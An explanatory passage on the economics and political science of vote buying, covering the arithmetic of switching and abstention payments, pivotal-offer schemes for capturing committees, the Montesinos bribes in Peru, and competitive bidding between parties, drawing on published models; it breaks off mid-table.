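# Vote Buying: How a Wealthy Minority Can Purchase an Outcome by Paying Opponents to Abstain or Switch

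## Why one vote is cheap: the arithmetic of buying a majority

Vote buying is the exchange of money, goods or favours for a person's vote or abstention. It happens in general elections, in legislatures, at shareholder meetings and on small committees. Some forms are legal, such as buying company shares for their votes, but handing cash to citizens at a general election is a crime in most democracies. Economists, political scientists and lawyers study vote buying partly because of a weakness in majority rule. Each vote counts the same however much the result matters to the voter, so someone with a great deal to gain may find it profitable to pay off part of an opposing majority, and the price can be tiny compared with what that majority loses.

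The buyer may be a person, a party or an interest group. A voter's or buyer's *stake* is what the outcome is worth to them, in money or its equivalent.

### Switches, abstentions and turnout

A *switching payment* goes to a voter who then votes against the side she prefers. An *abstention payment* goes to a likely opponent who then does not vote, a practice the literature also calls negative vote buying. A *turnout payment* goes to a likely supporter who would not otherwise have voted. US federal law forbids all three. 18 U.S.C. § 597 covers payments to vote, to withhold a vote, and to vote for or against a candidate. *Big Data Analytics and How to Buy an Election* (Sønderholm, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt, 2021) quotes the statute in full.

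Much of the work on these payments concerns political machines, parties that hand out food, medicine or cash in return for electoral support. Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter (2014), in *Varieties of Clientelism*, measure what a machine gets in net votes, the change in the gap between the two sides. A switch yields two net votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. An abstention yields one, and so does bringing a supporter to the polls, known as turnout buying. Greene (2024), in *The Machine Works*, argues that studies which lump the three payments together push the estimated effect of each toward zero, and that this is the main reason turnout buying looks ineffective.

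Suppose 1,000 people vote on a measure, with 600 against and 400 for (Sønderholm and colleagues use the same split). A tie defeats the measure. If the buyer pays 100 opponents to switch, the vote ties at 500, and one more switch passes the measure by 501 to 499. Paying opponents to abstain takes more people, because each abstention removes a vote against without adding one for. After 200 abstentions the vote is tied at 400, and one more passes the measure by 400 to 399. Paying supporters to turn out would not help here, since they all vote already. If there were another 201 supporters who normally stay home, paying them all to vote would pass the measure by 601 to 600.

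The buyer can win with either 101 switches or 201 abstentions. At $20 each, the switches cost $2,020, so abstentions are the better purchase if they cost less than about $10.05 each. In general, abstentions are worth buying only if each costs no more than about half as much as a switch.

Because real voters have different prices, a buyer can gain more by mixing types of payment. Gans-Morse and colleagues give a political machine $100 and twelve citizens with known prices between $10 and $50. If the machine spends everything on switches, it buys three, at $10, $40 and $50, for six net votes. If it always buys the cheapest net vote available, it gets eight: two switches at $10 and $40, two turnout payments at $10 and $20, one abstention at $10, and one $10 payment that brings in a non-voter who had no preference for the machine.

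### What a voter asks for her vote

The smallest payment for which a voter would agree to switch or abstain is her *reservation price*. Part of it depends on whether her vote is *pivotal*, that is, whether it changes the outcome given how everyone else votes. For a switch the price is

**(chance of being pivotal × stake) + the value of voting as one believes**

and for an abstention it is

**(chance of being pivotal × stake) + the value of voting as one believes − the cost of going to vote**

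The cost of voting is subtracted from the price of an abstention because someone who stays home saves the bus fare, the time in the queue and perhaps an hour's wages. Strictly, the pivotal term should also be smaller for an abstention, since abstaining affects the outcome only about half as much as switching sides. This rarely matters because the whole term is small in any sizeable electorate.

The formula is a simple version of one in *Vote Buying* by Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2004). They multiply the voter's stake by a single weight, which can represent either her own estimate of the chance that she decides the result or the satisfaction she gets from voting for the better side, whether or not her vote changes anything. Under either reading, they expect the weight to be small in a large election with a secret ballot. It may be large in a legislature, where constituents can see how their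 representative voted.

A voter values an *up-front payment* in full because it depends on what she does, not on who wins. A *campaign promise* pays out only if the promising side wins, regardless of how she voted, so a purely strategic voter discounts it by the same weight as before, the chance that her own vote brings about the win.

Gans-Morse and colleagues drop the pivotal term and let voters care only about expressing a preference and about the trouble of voting. The prices of a switch and an abstention can still differ sharply. Place the opposition party at −1 on a political scale and the machine at +1, and consider a voter at −0.5. Her satisfaction from voting falls with her distance from the party she votes for. She is 0.5 from the opposition and 1.5 from the machine, so the buyer must pay her the difference, 1.0, to switch, whatever her voting costs are. The price of an abstention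 depends on those costs, which can be negative if staying home would bring a fine or the disapproval of neighbours. At a net cost of −0.8, voting for the opposition gives her 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the buyer must pay 0.3 to keep her home. That is less than half the price of a switch, so the buyer pays her to abstain. At −1.2, an abstention costs 0.7, more than half the price of a switch, so the buyer pays her to switch. Gans-Morse and colleagues therefore expect compulsory voting to increase the buying of switches, because a fine for abstaining raises the price of an abstention but not the price of a switch.

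### How small the pivotal chance is

In an electorate of 1,001, our voter decides the result only if the other 1,000 split exactly 500 to 500. If each of them independently votes yes with a probability of 50%, the chance of that split is about 2.5%. With $100 at stake, the pivotal term adds about $2.50 to her price.

At 60%, the chance of a tie falls to about 3 in 100 billion. The larger side expects 600 votes, with a typical deviation of about 15, so a tie would require a deviation more than six times the typical size. The chance is the same whether the 60% are for or against. The pivotal term is then worth less than the smallest coin.

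*Casting the Decisive Vote*, by Toby Ord, explains why the second figure is misleading. The fixed-probability model assumes the voter knows exactly how the electorate leans, so it puts nearly all the probability in a narrow spike. The chance of a tie is large if the spike is at 50%, but almost zero if it is slightly to one side. The philosopher Jason Brennan used a leaning of 50.5% in an electorate the size of the American one and got odds of about 1 in 10^2,659. Ord points out that in 1985 a single vote decided control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters. Such a model would rule out an election like that for the lifetime of the universe.

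Ord's replacement requires one substantive assumption, that the voter's probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. The probability must then rise or stay level toward the centre on at least one side of the 50% mark. The total probability on that side is at least the underdog's chance of winning, and it is spread over half of the *n* possible counts. The probability at the centre is lowest when the spread is even, so the chance of a tie is at least 2 × (the underdog's chance of winning) ÷ *n*.

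| What the voter believes about the 1,000 others | Chance that her vote decides | Worth to her with $100 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Each votes yes with probability exactly 50% | about 1 in 40 | about $2.50 |
| Each votes yes with probability exactly 60% | about 3 in 100 billion | effectively nothing |
| Vote share uncertain, underdog has an even chance | at least 1 in 1,000 | at least 10 cents |
| Vote share uncertain, underdog has a 10% chance | at least 1 in 5,000 | at least 2 cents |
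| Vote share uncertain, underdog has a 1% chance | at least 1 in 50,000 | at least 0.2 cents |

In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman welcomed the argument. He added in the comments that the probability of casting a decisive vote can fall below one in *n* when the result is a foregone conclusion, as in California in a presidential election. Ord's formula allows for this, since the underdog's chance of winning there is close to zero.

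*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used polling data to estimate, a week before the 2008 US presidential election, the chance that one vote would decide it. The chance was about 1 in 60 million for the average voter and about 1 in 10 million in the few states where a vote mattered most, including New Mexico. A New Mexico voter who stood to gain $10,000 if their candidate won would have sold their vote for a tenth of a cent if they cared only about its chance of deciding the election.

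Nobody sells a vote for a tenth of a cent, because the price must also cover the other term in the formula, the value of voting as one believes, and whatever shame or legal risk the seller sees in the deal. The published version of *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) even assumes that sellers ignore the chance of being pivotal, an assumption it admits is "somewhat artificial". It also cites historical work by Anderson and Tollison, who claim that vote buying was widespread in Britain and the United States before the secret ballot and that the sums were quite small. Small sums fit the arithmetic, although poor voters would also have sold cheaply simply because they needed the money.

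### Lopsided majorities

Votes in a large majority can therefore be cheap, because opponents who feel sure of winning see little danger in selling. But the buyer also needs more of them, so the total cost could be higher or lower than with a small majority.

Suppose every opponent has $100 at stake and values voting as she believes at $10. In a close contest, with 505 opponents and 495 supporters, each opponent might see a chance of about 0.024 of casting the deciding vote and would want roughly $12.40 to switch. The buyer needs six switches and pays about $75. With 600 opponents and 400 supporters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is practically zero and a switch costs $10, but the buyer needs 101 of them and pays $1,010. The lopsided electorate is cheaper to buy only if voters place almost no value on voting as they believe, in which case the total cost is close to zero.

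The margin therefore matters much more than the size of the electorate, as Sønderholm and colleagues stress. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of about six million, so 538 abstentions among his voters would have given the state to Al Gore. By contrast, an electorate of 100,000 made up mostly of committed opponents might require 80,000 deals. The Florida figure makes vote buying look somewhat easier than it is, because nobody knew the margin beforehand, and a buyer working from forecasts has to pay for many votes that turn out to be unnecessary.

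### Paying $2,010 to do $60,000 of harm

Suppose each of the 600 opponents loses $100 if the measure passes. The buyer offers $10 for staying home, and 201 accept, so the measure passes by 400 to 399. The buyer has paid $2,010, and the opponents have lost $60,000 in total. The sellers are worse off too, since each gained $10 and lost $100.

Yet each had a good reason to accept. If the measure was going to fail whatever she did, she gains $10. If it was going to pass anyway, she loses $90 instead of $100. She regrets the sale only if her own vote would have decided the matter, in which case selling leaves her $90 worse off. Leaving aside the value and cost of voting itself, she does better to sell if she thinks the chance that her vote is decisive is below one in ten. Even in the dead heat shown in the table, that chance was only one in forty.

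With exactly 201 sellers, the count is 400 to 399, and any one of them could have defeated the measure by voting after all and producing a tie. A seller who foresaw this would want $100. The buyer can solve this by spending another $10 on a 202nd abstention, which makes the count 400 to 398, so that no single seller can change the result. Dekel and colleagues make the general point that one surplus vote can reduce everyone's chance of being pivotal to zero. A buyer can exploit the same fact more aggressively with a *pivotal offer*, which pays a voter only if her vote is pivotal.

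The seller ignores the harm to everyone else. A *voting externality* is the gain or loss that one person's vote brings to all the others bound by the result, and *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) traces the inefficiency of bought decisions to it. If the chance of being pivotal is 1 in 5,000, her expected loss from selling is 2 cents, but the expected loss to the other 599 opponents is about $12, more than the buyer pays her. If the opponents bargained as a group, they would refuse anything under $60,000. They could also try to outbid the buyer, and about $3.35 from each of the 600 would match the whole outlay. But a single contribution to such a fund makes as little difference as a single vote, so each opponent would again be tempted to hold back.

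A purchased outcome can still be a good one. If the 400 supporters each stood to gain $200, their total gain of $80,000 would exceed the opponents' $60,000 loss, and an honest count would have blocked a measure worth more than it cost. Dekel and colleagues find that outcomes can be efficient or inefficient with or without vote buying, because neither arrangement takes full account of what voters want. The price paid is almost no help in telling which outcomes are efficient. A payment of $2,010 shows that the buyer's stake is at least that much, but it doesn't measure the opponents' loss.

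### The rule decides what an abstention is worth

So far the measure has needed a majority of the votes cast. Under that rule, an opponent's abstention helps the measure half as much as a switch.

Many bodies instead require a majority of all members. In the same electorate, the measure then needs 501 votes in favour, regardless of turnout. Paying opponents to stay home does not help, because the measure still has only 400 supporters, so the buyer has to pay 101 opponents to switch. For a buyer who wants to block a measure, an abstention is as effective as a switch. If 510 members support the measure and 490 oppose it, ten abstentions or ten switches among the supporters reduce the votes in favour to 500 and defeat it. Under a majority of votes cast, the same buyer would need twenty abstentions.

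A turnout quorum, which voids the ballot unless enough people take part, helps the blocking side even more. The Council of Europe's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) recommends against such quorums and gives an example in which 48% of the electorate are in favour, 5% are against and 47% do not intend to vote. The 5% can win by staying home. In an electorate of 1,000 with a quorum of 501, a buyer who wants the measure to fail must cut turnout from 530 to 500. That takes only 30 abstentions, which the 50 opponents have every reason to supply for free. Without the quorum, the buyer would have to keep 430 supporters at home or switch 215 of them. Paying supporters to switch does not help prevent a quorum, because they still vote.

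The quorum does limit the opposite scheme, in which a buyer who wants a measure to pass pays opponents to stay away, because each abstention also lowers turnout. With 400 supporters this is not a problem, since 201 abstentions still leave 799 voters. With fewer than 251 supporters, a buyer who relies on abstentions alone would push turnout below the quorum before gaining a majority.

Parties respond to the incentive even when nobody pays them. In June 2025 Italy voted on five proposals about job protection and citizenship, which needed turnout of 50% plus one to pass. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and her allies encouraged their supporters to boycott the vote, and the referendum failed with turnout of around 30%, according to Africanews' *Italy's referendum on citizenship and labour laws fails due to low turnout* (2025). Turnout was so low that the proposals might well have missed the threshold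 without a boycott. In March 2026 Italy held a constitutional referendum on the judiciary that had no quorum, so opponents of the reform had to vote to defeat it. They won with 53.75%, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The results of the confirmatory constitutional referendum on justice*.

Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, examined every referendum held between 1970 and 2007 in the countries then in the European Union, and found that a turnout quorum raised abstention by more than ten percentage points. Herrera and Mattozzi (2010), in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, derive a "quorum paradox" in which expected turnout can exceed the quorum only if the quorum is not imposed. They add that a quorum does not necessarily favour the status quo, so the bias toward blocking in the worked example is common but not universal.

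Some quorums count only one side's votes. In October 2026 Slovenians voted on a law that opponents could strike down only with a majority and at least 339,706 votes against it. Early counts showed that they had both, according to the news site Siol's *Znani so prvi neuradni rezultati referendumov #vŽivo* (2026). This kind of rule makes paying opponents to abstain more effective for a buyer who wants the law to survive. If rejection in the town of 1,000 took 500 votes against, the buyer would need only 101 of the 600 opponents to stay home, rather than 201, because that would leave 499 votes against.

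## A developer and three neighbours: capturing a committee for almost nothing

A pivotal offer costs the buyer nothing unless someone's vote is pivotal, and in a committee the buyer can often make sure that no vote is. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó illustrates this with three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it for a very low price and fill it with houses. Each neighbour would lose an amount θ from the sale, so all three oppose it, but two yes votes are enough to approve it.

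Say θ is $100. Before the vote, the developer promises each neighbour $101 if she and exactly one other neighbour vote yes, and nothing otherwise. When exactly two neighbours vote yes, both votes are pivotal, so the developer is offering each pivotal voter slightly more than the harm she suffers. The table shows what one neighbour ends up with.

| How the other two vote | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
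|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | $0 |
| One yes, one no | $0 | −$100 + $101 = $1 |
| Both yes | −$100 | −$100 |

If the other two vote the same way, her vote changes nothing, so she may as well vote yes. If they split, voting no saves the green space, but voting yes leaves her a dollar better off. Voting yes is therefore never worse than voting no and sometimes better, which game theorists call *weakly dominant*. Her neighbours have the same incentives, so all three vote yes and the sale passes. The developer owes nothing because no vote was pivotal.

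A neighbour who is sure that the other two will vote the same way gains nothing by voting yes. In a later version of the paper, Dal Bó deals with this by adding a penny for any yes vote, pivotal or not. Voting yes is then strictly better for each neighbour whatever the other two do, and the green space costs the developer three cents in bribes. The neighbours are now in a prisoner's dilemma. They can meet beforehand and promise each other to vote no, but each still gains by breaking the promise.

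### Larger committees

The scheme works for a committee of any size under any majority rule short of unanimity, and the buyer doesn't have to approach everyone. In a committee of 101 where 51 votes decide, 52 pivotal offers are enough, because with 52 yes votes no single member can change the result. The buyer could also make offers to 70 members or to all 101, so it is hard to tell from the final margin whether anyone bought the vote. The scheme fails under unanimity, because every yes vote is then pivotal and the buyer must compensate every member in full.

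The price of the bribes does not depend on the harm. A developer who expects to make only $5 from the sale will still go ahead because the bribes cost three cents, even though the neighbours will lose $300. Dal Bó states that, in general, the purchased decision is inefficient whenever the buyer's gain is smaller than the members' combined loss. If one person owned the land and bore the whole loss, the developer would have to pay at least $300 and would give up.

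A committee can therefore be easier to corrupt than a single official. Dal Bó imagines a president who threatens to fire a regulator for approving bad projects. A firm that wants approval must then pay the regulator at least the lost wage. Suppose the president instead appoints a committee and threatens to fire all its members if they approve a bad project. The firm can then promise each member the lost wage for a pivotal vote, and it never has to pay.

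### What has to hold for the price to be zero

The developer has several advantages here that real buyers may lack, and Dal Bó removes them one at a time.

To make pivotal offers, the developer needs to see how each neighbour voted. If the ballot is secret, the developer can still promise two neighbours slightly more than $100 each if the sale goes through, for a total of just over $200. Paying two neighbours up front for yes votes costs about the same. In a committee with an odd number of members *N*, either method costs about θ × (*N* + 1)/2, which is full compensation for a bare majority. Seeing the votes therefore saves money only if the buyer uses that information to make pivotal offers. These prices assume that the buyer wants yes to be each paid member's better choice whatever the others do. A buyer willing to gamble on the members' expectations might pay less.

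In a general election, individual ballots are secret but vote shares are public. Dal Bó proves that payments tied to the number of yes votes can't capture a committee of three for free. For five or more members he finds a scheme that costs almost nothing, but the buyer has to promise some voters money for outcomes in which they voted no. Every voter also has to know all the offers and work out what they imply, so in an election the buyer would have to advertise the bribes in the mass media.

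The neighbours must also believe that the developer would pay. With three neighbours, at most two yes votes can be pivotal at once, so the largest possible bill is just over $200. Suppose the neighbours know what the sale is worth to the developer and dismiss any promises that could cost more than that. Capture is still almost free if the sale is worth more than $200. The developer can avoid paying for a majority by being able to afford one, and so gains by looking rich. A buyer in an ordinary market would rather hide how much the purchase is worth.

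Knowing how much each neighbour would lose matters less to the developer. If nobody could lose more than $500, an offer of $501 for a pivotal vote persuades all of them. The developer pays nothing either way, but the promises now have to be credible up to about $1,000.

The price is positive again if voting yes brings a neighbour a personal loss, whoever wins. This loss, which Dal Bó calls η, may be a bad conscience or, for a legislator, a worse chance of re-election. If η is $10, the developer can pay each neighbour $10 for voting yes and promise another $100 if her vote is pivotal, for a total of about $30, or fully compensate two neighbours at $110 each. The developer picks the cheaper method, so the price is the smaller of 3η and 2(θ + η). A pivotal offer removes the pivotal term from a neighbour's reservation price, leaving only the value of voting as she believes.

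For a committee of *N*, Dal Bó gives the price of the first method as *N*η. The buyer can pay less, because one vote beyond a majority is enough. In the committee of 101, paying 52 members $10 each costs $520, while the decision itself costs the members $10,100 in total.

The neighbours can raise the price as high as they like by signing a binding contract. Suppose they agree that anyone who votes no receives $50 from each of the others. Whatever the others do, voting yes now leaves a neighbour $100 worse off than voting no, just as a personal cost of $100 would. The price rises to $300, their entire loss. With larger transfers, they could price the developer out or take all of the developer's profit. They need money and a way to enforce the contract, and few committees have either. Dal Bó suggests that political parties can partly make up for this lack, because a party that can punish its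 members makes their promises to one another believable.

A committee without money or contracts can protect itself by changing its voting rule. Dal Bó lets the members first vote, in secret, on whether the sale should require unanimity. Each neighbour can see that if this motion fails she will lose $100 and get nothing for it, so she supports the motion, and the free scheme collapses. How much the developer must now spend depends on how easily the motion can pass:

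- If it needs all three votes, the developer can block it by compensating one neighbour, for about $100.
- If it needs two, the price is about $200.
- If any one neighbour can impose unanimity, the price is $300. Inefficient purchases then become impossible, but every member has a veto over everything.

Dal Bó sees a milder version of this remedy in the US Congress, where legislators can send a bill through an extra committee that might stop it. The preliminary vote has to be secret, or the developer could buy that too. A rival buyer would also end free capture, but free capture can survive if rivals have to pay even a small amount to enter.

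### Secret ballots for citizens, open votes for legislators

A citizen in a general election isn't accountable to anyone for her vote, so Dal Bó sets η at zero. If votes were public, a buyer could use pivotal offers and pay nothing, but with a secret ballot the buyer must fully compensate a majority. Dal Bó concludes that general elections should always be secret.

Legislators answer to constituents, who can remove them for passing a bad bill. Suppose each member of a committee of three loses θ if the bill passes and values her seat at η. If the votes are public, constituents remove only those who voted yes, and the buyer again pays the smaller of 3η and 2(θ + η). If the votes are secret, constituents can only replace the whole committee, so each member loses θ + η if the bill passes, and the buyer pays 2(θ + η). When θ is $100 and η is $50, the buyer pays $150 if the vote is open and $300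 if it is secret. When η rises to $300, the buyer pays $800 in both cases.

So in this model, secret voting never makes a legislature cheaper to buy, and sometimes makes it more expensive. Dal Bó still favours open votes where accountability is strong, because voters who can see the roll call can remove corrupt members and keep honest ones, which should make the legislature more honest over time. When members care much more about their seats than about the bill, open voting brings this benefit without making the legislature cheaper to buy.

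The argument depends on constituents being able to recognise a bad bill. If they mistake it for a good one and voting is public, they reward the legislators who sell their votes. A government can also make its pivotal offers to whole districts, such as roads and other public works. Legislators from those districts then face no punishment for voting yes, and capture may again be free. Dal Bó applies the same reasoning to central banks. In the early 2000s the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve published their votes, while the European Central Bank kept its votes secret. He thinks secrecy is sensible for a board whose members might come under national pressure.

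### A buyer who cannot tell who objects most

Pivotal offers are complicated, so a buyer may have to pay a flat sum for each yes vote instead. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, calculate what this costs when the buyer doesn't know how much each member objects. They find that the cost is more than zero, but often far less than full compensation.

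There are again three members, and the proposal needs two yes votes. If it passes, each member suffers a loss that only she knows. The buyer knows only that each loss is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer announces the payments publicly and wants to be certain of winning, even if the members settle on the stable voting pattern that gives the proposal the worst chance.

Suppose the buyer pays only two members. The third votes no, so the buyer needs both of the others, even when their losses are close to 1. Each knows that if the other accepts, her vote decides the outcome, so she won't accept less than her full loss. The buyer must therefore offer each of them 1, for a total of 2.

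Now suppose the buyer offers all three the same amount *b*. A member votes yes if *b* is greater than her loss multiplied by the chance that her vote is pivotal. Members with small losses therefore accept and those with large losses refuse, with a cutoff *v* somewhere between. Because losses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, *v* is also the probability that a given member votes yes. Her vote is pivotal when exactly one of the other two votes yes, which has probability 2*v*(1 − *v*). A member exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so

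**b = v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v)**

The right-hand side is zero when *v* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 8/27, or about 0.296, at *v* = 2/3. If the buyer offers 0.2, a cutoff of about 0.41 satisfies the equation, and the proposal passes only about 37% of the time. If the buyer offers more than 8/27, no cutoff satisfies it, and the only stable pattern is for all three neighbours to vote yes, however large their losses. Paying each of them just over 8/27 costs the buyer about 8/9 in total, which is less than half the cost of bribing two members.

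The members' combined loss averages 1.5, so a proposal that gains the buyer 1 does more harm than good on average. The buyer will still pay to get it passed.

### Why it pays to buy too many votes

Each additional bribe makes every other member's vote less likely to decide the outcome, so they will all accept smaller bribes. Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that if a proposal needs *m* yes votes, the cheapest way to guarantee it passes is to bribe at least 3*m*/2 − 1 members, or the whole committee if it is smaller than that. For large committees, this is about 50% more votes than the proposal needs. In a committee of 101 that needs 51 votes, the buyer should bribe at least 76 members.

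The 50% figure comes from the case where all members have almost the same loss. Suppose a proposal needs 50 votes. If the buyer pays exactly 50 members, each is pivotal when the others accept, so the bribes total 50 full losses. If the buyer pays 75, the members keep the price highest by voting yes just often enough that the other 74 cast 49 yes votes on average. Even then, the number varies by about four either way, and it equals 49, making a member pivotal, only about 10% of the time. Each member therefore accepts roughly a tenth of her loss, and the total falls to about 7.3 losses. With 100 bribes, the chance drops only to 8%, so the total rises to 8 losses.

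More generally, with *k* bribes the chance of being pivotal is roughly proportional to 1/√(*m*(1 − *m*/*k*)). The total cost is then proportional to *k*/√(1 − *m*/*k*), which is smallest at *k* = 3*m*/2. When members' losses vary more, extra bribes lower the price further, so the buyer should pay more people. If losses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the buyer should pay everyone.

The calculation for near-identical losses assumes that all bribed members follow the same rule, and it can fail if they don't. Suppose three members each lose exactly 1/2 and the buyer offers each of them slightly more than 1/4. One could accept while the other two refuse, and neither of those two would want to change her vote, since that would pass the proposal. The buyer would do better to pay two members 1/2 each. Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that this problem disappears when losses are spread at least as widely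 as in the 8/9 example, so that result is better supported than the general 50% rule.

The price changes again if members vote one after another instead of all at once. In the three-member example it rises from 8/9 to 1.5, but in a large body it falls. With 100 members, 51 votes needed, and losses spread evenly from 0 to 1, the price is about 4.1 if they vote simultaneously and exactly 2 if they vote in turn. The early voters take the money and rely on the later ones to stop the proposal. A senate that calls the roll in alphabetical order could be cheaper to buy than one that votes all at once.

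A buyer who can make pivotal offers still does better than with any of these schemes, but needs a larger visible budget. In the three-member example, the pivotal offers are credible only if the buyer could pay about 2, although the buyer never has to pay anything. With flat payments, the buyer spends 8/9 and needs a budget of only that amount.

### Peru, 2000: twelve legislators change sides

Bribe prices rarely become public. Peru is an exception because Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, collected receipts and filmed his deals. McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* to compare what he paid politicians, judges and television owners.

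Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. According to McMillan and Zoido, Montesinos paid twelve opposition legislators to join it. He bought five more who stayed in their own parties as informants. Nine of the twelve have a recorded monthly price:

| Monthly payment | Legislators who switched |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 |
| $20,000 | 4 |
| $15,000 | 2 |
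| $10,000 | 2 |
| None recorded | 3 |

The recorded payments total $180,000 a month. Some of the twelve also received cars, help in court or one-off sums of up to $100,000. A legislator's official pay in 1995 was about $4,500 a month, plus the same again for expenses. McMillan and Zoido estimate that the majority cost less than $300,000 a month. The figures come partly from receipts and partly from the testimony of Montesinos and his bookkeeper, who did not always agree. For one informant, their figures were $15,000 and $30,000.

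Twelve switches gave the government 63 seats when it needed 61, so no single defector could take away its majority. McMillan and Zoido explain the two extra purchases this way, and their explanation fits the models. Louis-Sidois and Musolff would advise a larger surplus, since their formula requires a buyer who is ten votes short to pay at least 14 people. But Montesinos tapped telephones and negotiated with legislators individually, so he probably knew much more about their prices than the buyer in that model does.

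He paid the legislators every month whether or not their votes decided anything, so these were not pivotal offers. The legislators also took real risks for the money, including prosecution. Their prices, one to five times a legislator's official pay and expenses, look like compensation for such personal costs (η in Dal Bó's model) and are far above the pennies in the neighbours' example.

Montesinos also paid the television channels more than $3 million a month in total. The largest alone received $1.5 million, about five times as much as the opposition politicians combined. A majority in Congress needed only some of the 69 opposition members, but any one widely watched channel could expose the government. Buying the channels was therefore like buying a committee under a unanimity rule, where each member can hold out for a large share of the buyer's gain. Bargaining power can't explain all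 of the tenfold difference in total payments, though. McMillan and Zoido also stress that television mattered more to the regime because it reached almost everyone. The channel owners were also richer than the legislators.

No court would have enforced these deals, so Montesinos paid in monthly instalments, which a legislator who defected would lose. He also had each legislator who switched sign a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party and a written pledge of loyalty. He could threaten to release the tapes, although doing so would have ruined him too. In September 2000 opposition politicians obtained the tape of legislator Alberto Kouri taking $15,000 and showed it at a press conference. A small cable channel that Montesinos had not bribed broadcast it repeatedly, the other channels followed, and the government collapsed. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

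### The puzzle of cheap bribes

Control of Peru's national legislature cost less than $300,000 a month, and such a low price is not unusual. In the 1790s, Georgia legislators sold 35 million acres of state land for $500,000, and all but two of those involved lost their seats at the next election. Economists call this pattern the Tullock paradox, after Gordon Tullock, who asked why political favours cost so much less than they are worth. Dal Bó cites US data in which interest groups receive benefits worth about 10,000 times what they spend on politics, and he offers costless capture as one possible explanation.

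Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Cheap Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, give another explanation that doesn't need pivotal offers. They argue that legislators sell their votes for less than they lose by selling because they can't coordinate. Voters often punish a whole legislature or party for a bad law, including members who opposed it. Once a legislator expects the law to pass, she will share the blame anyway, so she loses little by voting for it.

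In one example, five legislators vote on a law that is worth 14 to a lobbyist, who needs three votes. If the law passes, each legislator loses 10, however she voted. If it fails, anyone who voted for it loses 5. When everyone expects the law to fail, the lobbyist would have to pay 5 for each vote, or 15 in total, and gives up. When everyone expects it to pass, voting yes adds nothing to a legislator's loss, so a tiny bribe is enough. The legislators then lose 50 in total, although the law is worth only 14 to the lobbyist. An autocrat who bore the whole loss of 50 would have refused the bribe.

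A law worth 80 to the lobbyist always passes. Everyone knows the lobbyist could afford to pay 15, so everyone expects the law to pass, and the bribe falls to almost nothing. Rasmusen and Ramseyer conclude that lobbyists should spend their money on shaping expectations.

This kind of capture is more fragile than Dal Bó's. His neighbours vote yes whatever they expect of one another, so they can't prevent capture by talking beforehand. The five legislators could defeat the law worth 14 by promising each other to vote no, because nobody would then have a reason to break her promise. Louis-Sidois and Musolff rule out this kind of cheap capture by assuming that members settle on the voting pattern they prefer.

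A party leader can provide the assurance but can also use the same control to charge more. Rasmusen and Ramseyer point to Japan, where disciplined factions collected very large sums. One observer estimated that members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party received $2.5 billion in payoffs between 1966 and 1975. The model also predicts smaller bribes in larger legislatures, where coordination is harder, and larger bribes where voters are well informed and punish individual legislators for how they vote.

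Examples of cheap bribes don't show which explanation is right, and some fit none of these models. Rasmusen and Ramseyer mention Mario Biaggi, a New York congressman who received three Florida holidays worth $3,000 for saving a Brooklyn dockyard from bankruptcy. Biaggi used his own influence with the federal government, so the bribe wasn't small because members of a committee failed to coordinate. McMillan and Zoido give a simpler reason for the low prices in Peru: more legislators were for sale than Montesinos needed. Even so, he didn't push the price as low as he could. Montesinos told an associate that he had agreed without haggling when one congressman turned down $5,000 a month and asked for $20,000.

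The coordination account does help explain a second puzzle, which is why legislators pass laws against bribery and pay to enforce them. If bribes made legislators rich, they would lose a lot of money from a ban. But legislators whose bribes are smaller than their losses from the laws they sell have little to lose from a ban and may even gain, so voters should not find it hard to persuade them to pass one.

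## Two parties bidding for the same voters: cash now or promises later

Dal Bó's developer had no competitor, such as a conservation group that could also pay the three neighbours. Dekel and colleagues study two parties bidding for the same voters. They find that competition, which usually benefits sellers, helps voters only if the parties bid with campaign promises rather than up-front payments. Voters near the middle of the electorate can collect a large sum from promises. With up-front payments, voters get next to nothing, and the party that values winning more wins even if most voters oppose it.

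### Why cash and promises work differently

Suppose a voter would gain $100 if party X beat party Y, and thinks her vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the election. If Y promises to pay her $60 if it wins, she still votes for X. Her vote has the same small chance of securing either sum, so voting for X is worth 10 cents to her and voting for Y is worth 6 cents. If Y instead offers her $60 in cash for her vote, she compares the full $60 with 10 cents and sells her vote.

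So a promise has to outweigh her whole stake in the election, while cash only has to outweigh the tiny part that depends on her own vote. (The model leaves out the value of voting as one believes.)

A party that loses owes nothing on its campaign promises, but it must still pay for any votes it has bought.

In the model, each party knows what winning is worth to the other and how strongly every voter prefers one side. The parties take turns bidding, see all earlier bids, and cannot lower their offers. Bidding ends when each has had a turn without changing who would win. A party making campaign promises can offer different amounts to different voters, while a party paying up front names a single price and buys a bare majority at that price. The remaining voters then sell to the other party for whatever it has offered.

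### Three voters, two outcomes

Dekel and colleagues give an example with three voters. The first two prefer party X, by 3.1 and 2.1, and the third prefers party Y by 5.1. Winning is worth 2.2 to X and 4.2 to Y, and offers must be in whole units. Without payments, X wins by two votes to one.

If only campaign promises are allowed, the parties fight over the second voter, who is the cheapest for Y to win over.

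| Move | What she gets if X wins | What she gets if Y wins | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promises yet | 2.1 | 0 | X |
| Y promises her 3 | 2.1 | 3 | Y |
| X promises her 1 | 3.1 | 3 | X |
| Y raises its promise to 4 | 3.1 | 4 | Y |
| X raises its promise to 2 | 4.1 | 4 | X |

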